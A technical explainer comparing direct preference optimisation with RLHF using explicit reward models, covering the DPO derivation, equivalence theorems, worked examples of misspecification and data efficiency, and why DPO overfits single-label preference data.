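# Does Direct Preference Optimisation Lose Robustness or Generalisation Compared with Explicit Reward Models?

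## What is the game between policy and reward model, and how does DPO remove it?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the recorded judgements with a single loss function, without a separate reward model.

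DPO caught on because RLHF was hard to run. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF when DPO appeared in May 2023, and that they needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. DPO also set off a fierce argument about how best to learn from preferences, much of it about what the reward model was doing in RLHF.

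### Preference pairs and the reward model

Researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and π(y | x) is the product of the token probabilities. Before preference training, the policy usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train it to reproduce good example answers.

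Preference data come in pairs of responses. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new date. The other advises the student to blame a busy week and let the professor deal with it. A labeller marks the first as chosen and the second as rejected. One of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used, from the AI company Anthropic, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in such a pair.

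To turn these labels into scores, both methods assume that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number for how good it is, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which its two namesakes published in 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

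Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred to another with equal reward. A lead of 1 raises that to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 to about 88 per cent. The model can represent labellers who sometimes change their minds, but not cyclic preferences. Zeng and colleagues construct three labellers, each consistent, whose pooled votes favour answer 1 over 2, answer 2 over 3 and answer 3 over 1, each by two to one. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The standard forms of RLHF and DPO both assume Bradley-Terry, so they share this weakness.

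An explicit reward model is a network that learns r. Developers often start from a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs one number. They then look for the parameters that make the recorded labels most likely, which means minimising, on average over the pairs,

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. This is ordinary binary classification. Only the difference between the scores enters, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. DPO depends on this fact.

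In the second stage the scores reshape the policy. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a fixed copy of the policy from before preference training. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

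Text comes in discrete tokens, so developers cannot maximise this objective by differentiating it directly. They instead use reinforcement learning, commonly an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples responses from the policy, scores them, raises the probability of those that did better than expected, and repeats, keeping each policy update small.

### The two-player game

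Before any of this reached language models, researchers had studied what happens when a scorer and a policy learn together. The setting was imitation learning, in which a machine has an expert's demonstrations to go on and no reward signal. Inverse reinforcement learning tackles the problem by searching for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour comes out best. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from this min-max formula:

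min over π, max over c in C, of E_π[ c(s, a) ] − E_expert[ c(s, a) ]

Here s is a situation, a an action, and c a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. For any given policy, the inner player in the formula picks the cost function from the set C on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. The outer player then changes the policy to shrink this gap. A policy that closes the gap for every cost in C does at least as well as the expert by the expert's own cost function, whatever that is, as long as C contains it.

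Their practical algorithm borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network produces fake data and a discriminator network learns to tell it from real data. Here the discriminator learns to tell the policy's actions from the expert's, and its output serves as the policy's cost. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy. On nine simulated control tasks, this method mostly beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly to copy the recorded actions. With a simulated humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance, while the adversarial method matched the expert at every dataset size tried. Cloning did better on one task, moving a simple arm to a target, where it needed less data.

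Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that the resemblance between the two fields is exact under one condition. If the generator's probabilities are computable and the discriminator uses them, GAN training optimises the same objective as a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. Language models meet the condition. But so does the obvious objection: with the probabilities in hand, why not skip the game and fit the data by maximum likelihood? Finn and colleagues answered that a model too small to represent the data will, under maximum likelihood, spread itself over everything and put much of its probability on nonsense in between. Adversarial training gives up some variety and keeps the samples plausible. They added that a flexible scoring function is generally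 much easier to design than an equally flexible generator, a thought that comes back in the modern case for explicit reward models. (Ermon and Finn both went on to co-write the DPO paper.)

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a general account of the game. A learner picks a policy, a discriminator picks a function f, and the payoff is the average of f under the learner minus its average under the expert. If the learner's options include the expert's policy, the value of the game is 0, because copying the expert exactly makes the two averages equal for every f. The paper also bounds how far an imperfect learner can fall short of the expert. When the learner samples its own behaviour and f stands for a per-step reward, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. A version that uses only recorded expert data can fall short in proportion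 to the length squared, since early mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations and more mistakes. How far this carries over to text is doubtful. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model cannot take back a token, so it does not obviously get the usual benefit of practice, which is learning to recover from errors.

For language models, Zeng and colleagues write the game as

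max over r, min over π, of E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is an expert's response and y′ the policy's own. The reward model learns to score the expert above the policy, the policy learns to close the gap, and the two updates alternate.

Ordinary RLHF implements only half of this game. Developers fit the reward model once, on pairs from an earlier stage, then freeze it and train only the policy. Suppose the labelled pairs happened to favour longer responses, so that the reward model scores length slightly higher. Reinforcement learning will then make the responses longer. In the full game, the reward model would next train on comparisons between these bloated responses and good ones, and learn to score the bloated ones lower. In RLHF, the frozen model keeps rewarding length, and only the KL penalty limits the damage.

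Developers can bring the other player back by working in rounds: sample from the current policy, have people or a trusted judge label the new responses, retrain the reward model, and optimise again. Lambert describes modern post-training as many rounds of feedback and optimisation, with DPO as one of the optimisers that fit in the loop. Strictly speaking this is not adversarial, because nobody selects the reward model to make the policy look bad. It has much the same effect, since whatever the policy has learned to exploit turns up in the next batch of labels. (Pessimistic training methods come closer to the original min-max, pitting the policy against the least favourable reward that still fits the data.)

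### Merging the two players

Two networks that learn against each other are hard to keep stable, so *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses *IQ-Learn* (2021), an imitation method by Garg and colleagues that replaces both networks with one function, Q, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Q determines the policy, because the probability of an action is proportional to e^Q. It also determines the reward, because for a fixed policy, as *RIZE* (2025) explains, every Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function. Training Q therefore trains the policy and the reward together.

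DPO makes a similar move for preference data, with the language model itself as the single function. The derivation starts from the RLHF objective and asks which policy would maximise it if there were no limit on what a policy could represent. For a single prompt the answer has a closed form:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z(x), the sum of all those products, so that the total comes to 1. To see why nothing beats it, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

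r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Put this expression for r into the RLHF objective and the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r)

Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π_r.

The formula had been known for years, and on its own it is of little use, because Z(x) sums over every response the model could write. The Llama 3 model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 responses of a hundred tokens. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that preference learning never needs Z. The second equation expresses the reward through the policy, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), and it drops out:

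r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log( π_r(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π_r(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

The last step is to put this difference into the reward model's loss and to write the policy in training, π, where the formula has the best policy, π_r. The result is the DPO loss, again averaged over the preference pairs:

−log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

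Every quantity in the DPO loss is a probability that the policy or the reference model can compute in one pass over the text. The implicit reward is β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). It is positive for responses that training has made more likely than they were under the reference model and negative for those it has made less likely.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, by an amount that depends on how wrong the implicit reward is. Pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly therefore have a large effect, which shrinks to almost nothing for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

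In principle, the substitution does not narrow the range of rewards that DPO can learn. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has such an equivalent of the form β log( π / π_ref ). Replacing π_r with π is more delicate, because the formula holds for a policy that is already optimal for some reward, and DPO applies it to whatever policy training has reached so far. Zeng and colleagues describe this as dropping a constraint. Swamy and colleagues proved in 2025 that the two routes still end at the same policy in an idealised case, but the conditions are strict.

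### A worked example

In a small example, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their true rewards are 1, 0 and 2, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by e raised to the reward gives 1.36, 0.30 and 1.48. These add up to Z = 3.14, and dividing by Z gives the best policy's probabilities, which are about 0.43, 0.10 and 0.47.

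C has the highest reward, yet the best policy produces it less than half the time. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. The unchanged reference model scores 0.90. The best policy has an average reward of 1.38 and a KL penalty of 0.23, for a net score of 1.14.

DPO runs this calculation backwards. The implicit rewards for A, B and C are the logarithms of the ratios 0.43/0.5, 0.10/0.3 and 0.47/0.2, which are −0.14, −1.14 and 0.86 when calculated before rounding. Adding log Z, which is 1.14, to each gives the original rewards of 1, 0 and 2. Without knowing Z, we could not recover this constant, but we would still know that C's reward is 1 higher than A's and A's is 1 higher than B's. The Bradley-Terry model needs only these differences. So if DPO had unlimited comparisons among the three responses, labelled according to these rewards,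 its loss would be lowest at exactly this policy, without the use of a reward model.

In the same example, suppose the frozen reward model mistakenly scores B, the worst response, at 3 instead of 0.

| | A | B | C | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| Same, with B mis-scored as 3 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
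| Best policy, β = 10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Same, with B mis-scored as 3 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.87 |

With β at 1, optimising against the faulty scores raises the measured average from 1.8 to 2.5 but lowers the true average from 0.90 to 0.49. A penalty ten times stronger prevents most of this loss, but it also prevents most of the gain when the scores are right. Another round of labelling would correct the fault, because the policy now answers B two times in three and labellers would almost certainly notice.

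DPO removes the separate reward model. The policy can no longer drift toward responses that such a model overrates, because it is by construction the best policy for its own implicit reward. In RLHF, the reward model and a half-trained policy can rank responses differently, and that difference drives the training. DPO also removes the value network that PPO keeps in memory, and it needs no sampling during training because it uses only responses already in the dataset.

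DPO cannot remove disagreement between the implicit reward and the people whose preferences it represents. If misleading labels, or a lack of comparisons involving response B, raise B's implicit reward, then by definition the policy has become more likely to produce B. There is no later stage at which a penalty or rechecking the scores might contain the error.

DPO looked better than PPO in the first experiments. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's did so about 57 per cent of the time, each at its best setting. In direct comparisons, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises beyond its training distribution compared with an explicit reward model, and what over-optimisation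 looks like without one.

### What "robustness" can mean

Those two questions are different, but papers discuss both, along with others, under "robustness" or "generalisation". A method can do well on one and badly on another.

One sense of generalisation is how often the explicit reward model and the implicit reward each pick the response that people prefer from pairs absent from their training data. The test is harder when the responses come from a different policy than the one that wrote the training pairs. In their 2025 experiments, Swamy and colleagues measured this by best-of-N selection: they sampled N responses, kept the one with the highest score, and had a judge compare it with a baseline. Such tests evaluate the policy only as a scorer, not the quality of its own writing.

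Most users care more about what the policy writes when the prompts change. The wording may change, as when a familiar request is phrased in an unfamiliar way, or the domain may change, as when Rafailov and colleagues had policies trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles. A good reward model does not guarantee good behaviour on such prompts, because under RLHF it shapes the policy only during training and is no longer used when the policy responds to users.

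Bad labels are a problem with the training data. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some upsets, since a response whose reward is lower by 1 should still win about 27 per cent of its comparisons. Labels become a problem when they are wrong more often than that, or wrong in a consistent direction. DPO gives a large weight to a mislabelled pair that the policy ranks correctly, because the loss treats the label as correct. The explicit reward model's loss has the same form and weighting, so any difference in how the two methods tolerate bad labels must come from elsewhere, such as the second stage of RLHF or the way each network fits its data.

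Over-optimisation, the failure in the third row of the table, occurs when the measured objective keeps improving while true quality falls. In RLHF the measured objective is the reward model's score. In DPO it is the training loss, or the gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected responses. A reward model can rank responses well and still be vulnerable to over-optimisation. Even if it orders 95 per cent of ordinary pairs correctly, reinforcement learning does not sample its mistakes at random. Training moves the policy towards responses that score too high, and a few of those may be enough to spoil it.

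## When do the two routes lead to the same policy?

Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training always finds the exact optimum. But in their own experiments and in the earlier comparisons they cite, RLHF, the two-stage route, did better. At least one of the assumptions must therefore fail in practice, and which method does better depends on which assumption fails.

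### One projection or two

The simplest version of the proof leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability more evenly over responses. In this setting, any policy π also defines a reward model, r(x, y) = log π(y | x). The theorem assumes that the set of explicit reward models and the set of these policy-based ones contain exactly the same functions.

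Without its reference model, DPO makes a single projection. It picks the available policy whose predicted preferences are closest to the recorded ones, as measured by a KL divergence averaged over the data, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood. RLHF makes two projections. It first picks the reward model whose predicted preferences are closest to the data by the same measure. It then picks the policy closest to the ideal distribution for that reward model, which gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward. This second KL divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses, so reinforcement learning has to sample from the policy.

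The proof starts from the fact that both methods first minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same minimum. If π̂ is DPO's policy, RLHF's reward model is r = log π̂. The ideal distribution for that reward is proportional to e^(log π̂), which is π̂. Since π̂ is one of the available policies, the second projection returns exactly π̂, and RLHF reaches the same policy as DPO with an extra step.

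When the reference model is restored, Swamy and colleagues also need the policy class to contain the policies that would fit the data best if there were no limits on what a policy could express. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this condition by matching explicit reward models to DPO's implicit rewards, which already include the reference model.

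The theorem holds for any dataset, however small or patchy. It shows that RLHF and DPO have the same set of optimal policies, but a training run ends at only one of them. If no preference pair includes a certain response, the loss is the same whatever probability the policy gives that response, so many policies are optimal. RLHF and DPO are therefore not guaranteed to reach the same one.

A more general argument also seems to count against reward models. Processing data can lose information about its source but never add any, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. A reward model is made by processing the preference pairs and the network it started from, so its scores for fresh responses are not new human judgements. As Swamy and colleagues point out, any information it can give the policy was already available to DPO.

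The inequality is correct, but it concerns only the amount of information, not how well a learner can use it. A straight line fitted to noisy measurements contains less information than the measurements, yet it often predicts the next measurement better. A reward model could help in the same way if the true reward is simple and the reward model favours simple functions.

### When one model falls short

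In practice the reward model and the policy may differ greatly in what they can express. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system in which Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. Shi and colleagues analyse what happens when the reward model, the policy or both are misspecified, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters gives the right answer. They keep the other ideal conditions, unlimited preference data and exact optimisation. They judge each final policy by its value, the RLHF objective computed with the true reward.

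Their proofs use prompts with only three possible responses. Suppose responses A and B each have a true reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, β = 1, and the reference model produces each response a third of the time. The best policy splits nearly all its probability evenly between A and B and has a value of 11.59.

Now suppose the policy has a single adjustable number, x, between −4 and 4, and produces A, B and C in proportion to e^(x/2), e^(−x/2) and 1. This policy cannot make both A and B more likely than C, because raising A's probability relative to C's lowers B's by the same factor. With the right reward, RLHF sets x to 4 (−4 would do equally well). The policy then produces A 87 per cent of the time, C 12 per cent and B less than 2 per cent, and its value is 9.93.

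DPO stays at x = 0, where the value is 8.00. The comparisons of A with C push x up, the comparisons of B with C push it down equally, and the even split between A and B also favours zero. DPO fits all the preferences at once, whereas RLHF only has to find a policy that earns a high reward. Shi and colleagues prove that in this example online DPO, which gathers new preference labels on the policy's own responses, also stays at zero, even with a sampling scheme that others designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

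The opposite case puts the same limitation on the reward model, so its score for C always lies midway between its scores for A and B. The best fit to the preferences then gives all three responses the same score. Because the scores are equal, reinforcement learning returns the reference model, which has a value of 8.00. DPO, with a policy that can set the three probabilities freely, reaches 11.59.

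The table shows the general results of Shi and colleagues, with the values from this example in brackets.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Equal (11.59 each) | DPO at least as good (RLHF 8.00, DPO 11.59) |
| **Policy class does not** | RLHF at least as good (RLHF 9.93, DPO 8.00) | Either may win (8.00 each if both have the same limitation) |

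When both models have exactly the same limitations, the two methods perform equally well, as in the equivalence theorem. Online DPO can then do better than both. If A's reward is 24 instead of 12, RLHF and ordinary DPO reach a value of about 15.6, while online DPO reaches about 20.3. It gains this advantage because more and more of its new comparisons involve A, the response its policy has come to favour. The comparison is not quite fair, because online DPO receives true preference labels on the new responses, while RLHF's reward model is trained only on the old ones.

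When the two models fall short in different ways, whether RLHF or DPO does better can depend on luck. In one example, A and B are equally good and C is worse, but the only available reward function ranks A first, C second and B last. RLHF still beats DPO, 0.73 to 0.67, because the mistaken ranking pushes the policy to favour A over B. In another example, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF do worse than DPO, but only by about five millionths. These examples prove that either result is possible, but not how often each occurs.

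Shi and colleagues conclude that, in general, comparing DPO with RLHF comes down to which reward is better, because DPO's policy is the best one for its implicit reward and RLHF's is the best available for its explicit reward. The better reward has to be the one that leads to a better policy, because the reward that ranked B last predicted the preferences less well than DPO's implicit reward but still produced the better policy.

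### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers with separate labels for the better and the safer response. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples. The true reward was the score from an existing model that rates harmlessness.

In the strong-reward condition, RLHF used this harmlessness model itself. In the weak-reward condition, it used a copy of the fine-tuned model with only the last block and a new output layer trained on the safety labels. To weaken the policy, the researchers froze the first half of its blocks. They compared RLHF with online DPO and ran every experiment with three random seeds.

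The results matched the theory. RLHF did better with a strong reward model and a weak policy, and DPO did better with a weak reward model and a strong policy. When both were weak, DPO did better, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being even more limited than the policy.

When both were strong, the result depended on the size of the rewards. Shi and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF clearly outperformed DPO at the largest scale. They had predicted this from the Bradley-Terry curve, which is almost flat for large differences in reward. A response whose reward is 4 higher wins about 98 per cent of comparisons, and one whose reward is 8 higher wins 99.97 per cent. Preference labels therefore barely distinguish the two cases, whereas RLHF uses the reward scores directly.

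These tests show the predicted effects in a real network, but the design of each condition favours one side. In the strong-reward condition, RLHF uses the true reward rather than a learned one. In the weak-reward condition, DPO learns from better feedback than RLHF, because Shi and colleagues define online DPO as using fresh labels that follow the true preferences. A developer with one fixed set of human labels has neither advantage.

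Shi and colleagues also use their theory to explain earlier results. For instance, they suggest that DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper because PPO's reward model was weak, having started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. That may well be right, but the original experiments did not vary the strength of the reward model, so they do not test this explanation.

### How often each pair appears

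In the example with A, B and C, DPO merely failed to improve on the reference model. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) showed that DPO can also make the policy worse, and that whether it does can depend on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

Their analysis treats DPO as a weighted projection. It selects the implicit reward whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. If the policy can express the true reward, these weights make no difference, because a single implicit reward matches every win rate. Otherwise DPO can't match them all, and the pairs with the most comparisons have the most influence on the reward it selects.

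Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model again produces each a third of the time. The policy again has one parameter, θ, and produces the three responses in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. From most to least likely, the order is A, C, B if θ is positive and B, C, A if θ is negative, so no value of θ can produce the true order, which is B, A, C.

If most of the comparisons are between A and C, DPO mainly has to fit A's usual wins over C. This requires a positive θ, which also makes B the least likely response. If most are between A and B, the fitted θ is negative and B becomes the most likely. The table gives the results for β = 1, assuming unlimited data in the stated proportions.

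| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, A–B 100 times as common as each other pair | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| DPO, A–C 100 times as common as each other pair | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

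In the fourth row, DPO cuts the probability of the best response by more than two thirds, although every label comes from the true rewards and the data include every pair. More data in the same proportions would not change this, and better coverage would not help because the reference model already produces all three responses equally often. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, but in this example a positive θ lowers the average reward for any β.

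The last row assumes that RLHF already knows the true reward, which makes the comparison with DPO less informative. An explicit reward model with the same limitation as the policy would make the same compromise as DPO and, by the equivalence argument, lead to the same policy. A reward model flexible enough to score the three responses independently would match all three win rates, whatever the mix of comparisons. The example therefore supports using a more flexible reward model, and a separate network is one way to get one. Gopalan and colleagues propose another way, adding adjustable terms to the DPO loss to absorb the misfit.

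Real language models are misspecified in the strict sense, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses and so cannot set every probability independently. But a policy with billions of parameters may come close enough for the misfit to be harmless, and an example with one parameter cannot show whether it does.

### When data are limited

With limited data, each method's error depends on how much it has to learn. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of the two methods for simple models in which the reward depends on d_R features of a response and the policy on d_P features. With n preference pairs, RLHF's shortfall in true reward includes an error of order √(d_R / n), and DPO's includes one of order d_P / (βn). Both methods also lose some reward in proportion to β, because the penalty keeps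 the policy from fully maximising it.

If β is about √(d_P / n), DPO's error becomes √(d_P / n), and the two formulas differ only in the number of features. With four times as many policy features as reward features, DPO would need roughly four times as many comparisons for the same error. Nika and colleagues also considered rewards that the reward model cannot represent. RLHF then has an extra error that more data does not reduce, while DPO can shrink its extra error by lowering β. This fits the later finding that DPO does better when only the reward model is too weak.

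Shi and colleagues argue that DPO can need more data even when both models have the same number of features. Their reason is that a policy writes one token at a time. A reward model can wait for the complete response before it gives a score. A policy has to choose the first token according to what is likely to follow, so it must also represent a value function, which gives the prospects of each unfinished response. For the policy that DPO aims at, the value of an unfinished response is

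β log E[ e^(r/β) ]

where r is the reward of the finished response and the average runs over the ways in which the reference model might finish it.

Suppose an answer has two tokens and earns a reward of 2 if the second is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first token is either "Yes" or "Well". After "Yes" the reference model gets the second token right 90 per cent of the time, and after "Well" only 10 per cent. With β = 1, the two values are

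after "Yes": log( 0.9 × e² + 0.1 ) = 1.91

after "Well": log( 0.1 × e² + 0.9 ) = 0.49

If the reference model starts with each word half the time, the best policy starts with "Yes" about 80 per cent of the time. The reward depends only on whether the second token is correct, but the policy must also learn how the reference model tends to continue after each opening. With a different reference model, the reward would stay the same but the policy would have new values to learn. Swamy and colleagues likewise describe a policy's token scores as a Q-function, which gives the long-run value of each choice and is often more complicated than the reward.

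Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for sparse rewards, which depend on only k of d features. They measure error as the average squared mistake in the reward difference between the two responses in a pair, taken over the n training pairs. A reward model fitted to find a sparse solution can reach an error of order k log d / n. The value function combines the reward with the reference model's output probabilities, which can make all d features matter, so DPO's error is of order d / n.

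With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is about 69, so DPO's error is larger by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. With 50 relevant features, the factor falls to about 3. The second figure may be more realistic. In a study by Yao and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, effective reward models used between 4.2 and 7.5 per cent of their features, which for 1,000 features gives a factor between about 2 and 3.5.

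The theorem depends on a specific construction in which every response has two tokens and, in the data, the second always repeats the first. Under the reference model, the second token does not depend on the first. Shi and colleagues design the features so that the value function involves many of them. Both methods start with the correct parameters for the second token. The theorem does not extend directly to responses of three or more tokens.

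To achieve an error of k log d / n, the reward model must search for the best set of k features, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. For a practical method that penalises large weights, Shi and colleagues prove only an error of order √(k log d / n). Their lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least of order d² log d, or about 7 million comparisons for 1,000 features. With that much data and 50 relevant features, the formulas give 0.007 for the practical method and 0.00014 for DPO. The practical method may do better than its guarantee, but the reward model's advantage is proven only when it uses the impractical search.

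DPO's disadvantage also comes partly from missing information about the reference model's contribution to the value function. With that information, DPO could estimate a sparse correction to the contribution and reach the same error as the reward model. The information is available in principle, since the reference model is available during training, but the standard DPO loss has no way to use it.

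The broader claim that explicit reward models need less data has some direct support. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, both as an explicit reward model and with DPO. They trained separate models on the labels for the better response and the labels for the safer one. All the models reached at least 85 per cent accuracy on their training pairs. For both kinds of label, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. They did not measure whether the rewards were sparse, so something other than sparsity may explain the advantage.

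## Why does DPO overfit its preference data?

A preference dataset usually has only one label for each pair of responses. If 80 per cent of people would choose response A over response B, the data record just one person's choice, so A looks certain to win or, one time in five, certain to lose. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO, given enough training on such data, stops producing the rejected response altogether, however large β is.

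### A margin without a limit

For a single pair, let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one:

h = log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βh), where the margin, βh, is the gap in implicit reward. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum.

Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the reference model produces each half the time, and the one label favours A.

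| Margin | Loss | Probability of B, β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.0067 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | about 0 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.0067 |

With a larger β, the policy moves less for the same margin, so the probability of B falls more slowly. But it still falls towards zero, because a larger margin always gives a lower loss.

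Many labels for the same pair would limit the margin. If 80 per cent of them favoured A, the loss would be lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and would rise beyond it. The policy would then produce A 80 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 53 per cent with β = 10, so β would control how far the policy moves from the reference model. A few extra labels are not enough, since three labellers would all choose A about half the time, and in those cases the margin would again have no limit.

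Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy experiment with three responses, one label for each pair and 18,000 training steps. At every β they tried, DPO converged on always giving the response that had won both its comparisons. If a response loses its only comparison, its probability goes to zero in the same way. They consider this case much more common in real data, where many responses appear only once.

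Real training is less extreme. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs have some of the same effect as repeated labels on one pair. The weight on each pair's gradient also shrinks as the margin grows, to about a quarter of its initial value at a margin of 2 and about 1 per cent at a margin of 5. Most DPO runs make only a few passes over the data and stop long before the limit.

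### Why a separate reward model suffers less

In theory, RLHF with an explicit reward model has the same fault. The reward model is trained with the same loss, so the gap between its scores for A and B should also grow without limit. If the gap is infinite, the best policy never produces B, however strong the KL penalty.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this overfitting because reward models underfit in practice. Suppose regularisation leaves the reward model scoring A 2 points higher than B. Reinforcement learning treats that gap as fixed, so the policy produces B 12 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 45 per cent with β = 10. These figures match the table's second row, so DPO would reach the same policy if it stopped at a margin of 2. However, RLHF developers can choose when to stop fitting the labels before the policy changes at all, whereas every DPO step that fits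 the labels also changes the policy. The explanation is plausible, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not measure how much real reward models underfit.

RLHF's KL penalty is another safeguard, because it is computed on the policy's own samples. If the policy becomes 1,000 times as likely as the reference model to give some response, the log of that ratio is 6.9, and reinforcement learning subtracts 6.9β from the reward each time the policy samples that response. DPO computes the ratio only for responses in its dataset, so the same drift on any other response adds nothing to the loss.

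In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty in RLHF with an entropy bonus and trained Pythia models, which are open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. With 2.8 billion parameters, every such run over-optimised and failed to beat the supervised starting point, even at learning rates 10 and 20 times lower than the one at which runs with the KL penalty stayed stable. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did train stably at a low learning rate, though the smaller one did about as well without the entropy bonus. Each setting had only one run, so the different result at 2.8 billion may be chance. Still, the results suggest that a reward model alone gives little protection against over-optimisation, and that much of the protection in RLHF comes from the KL penalty.

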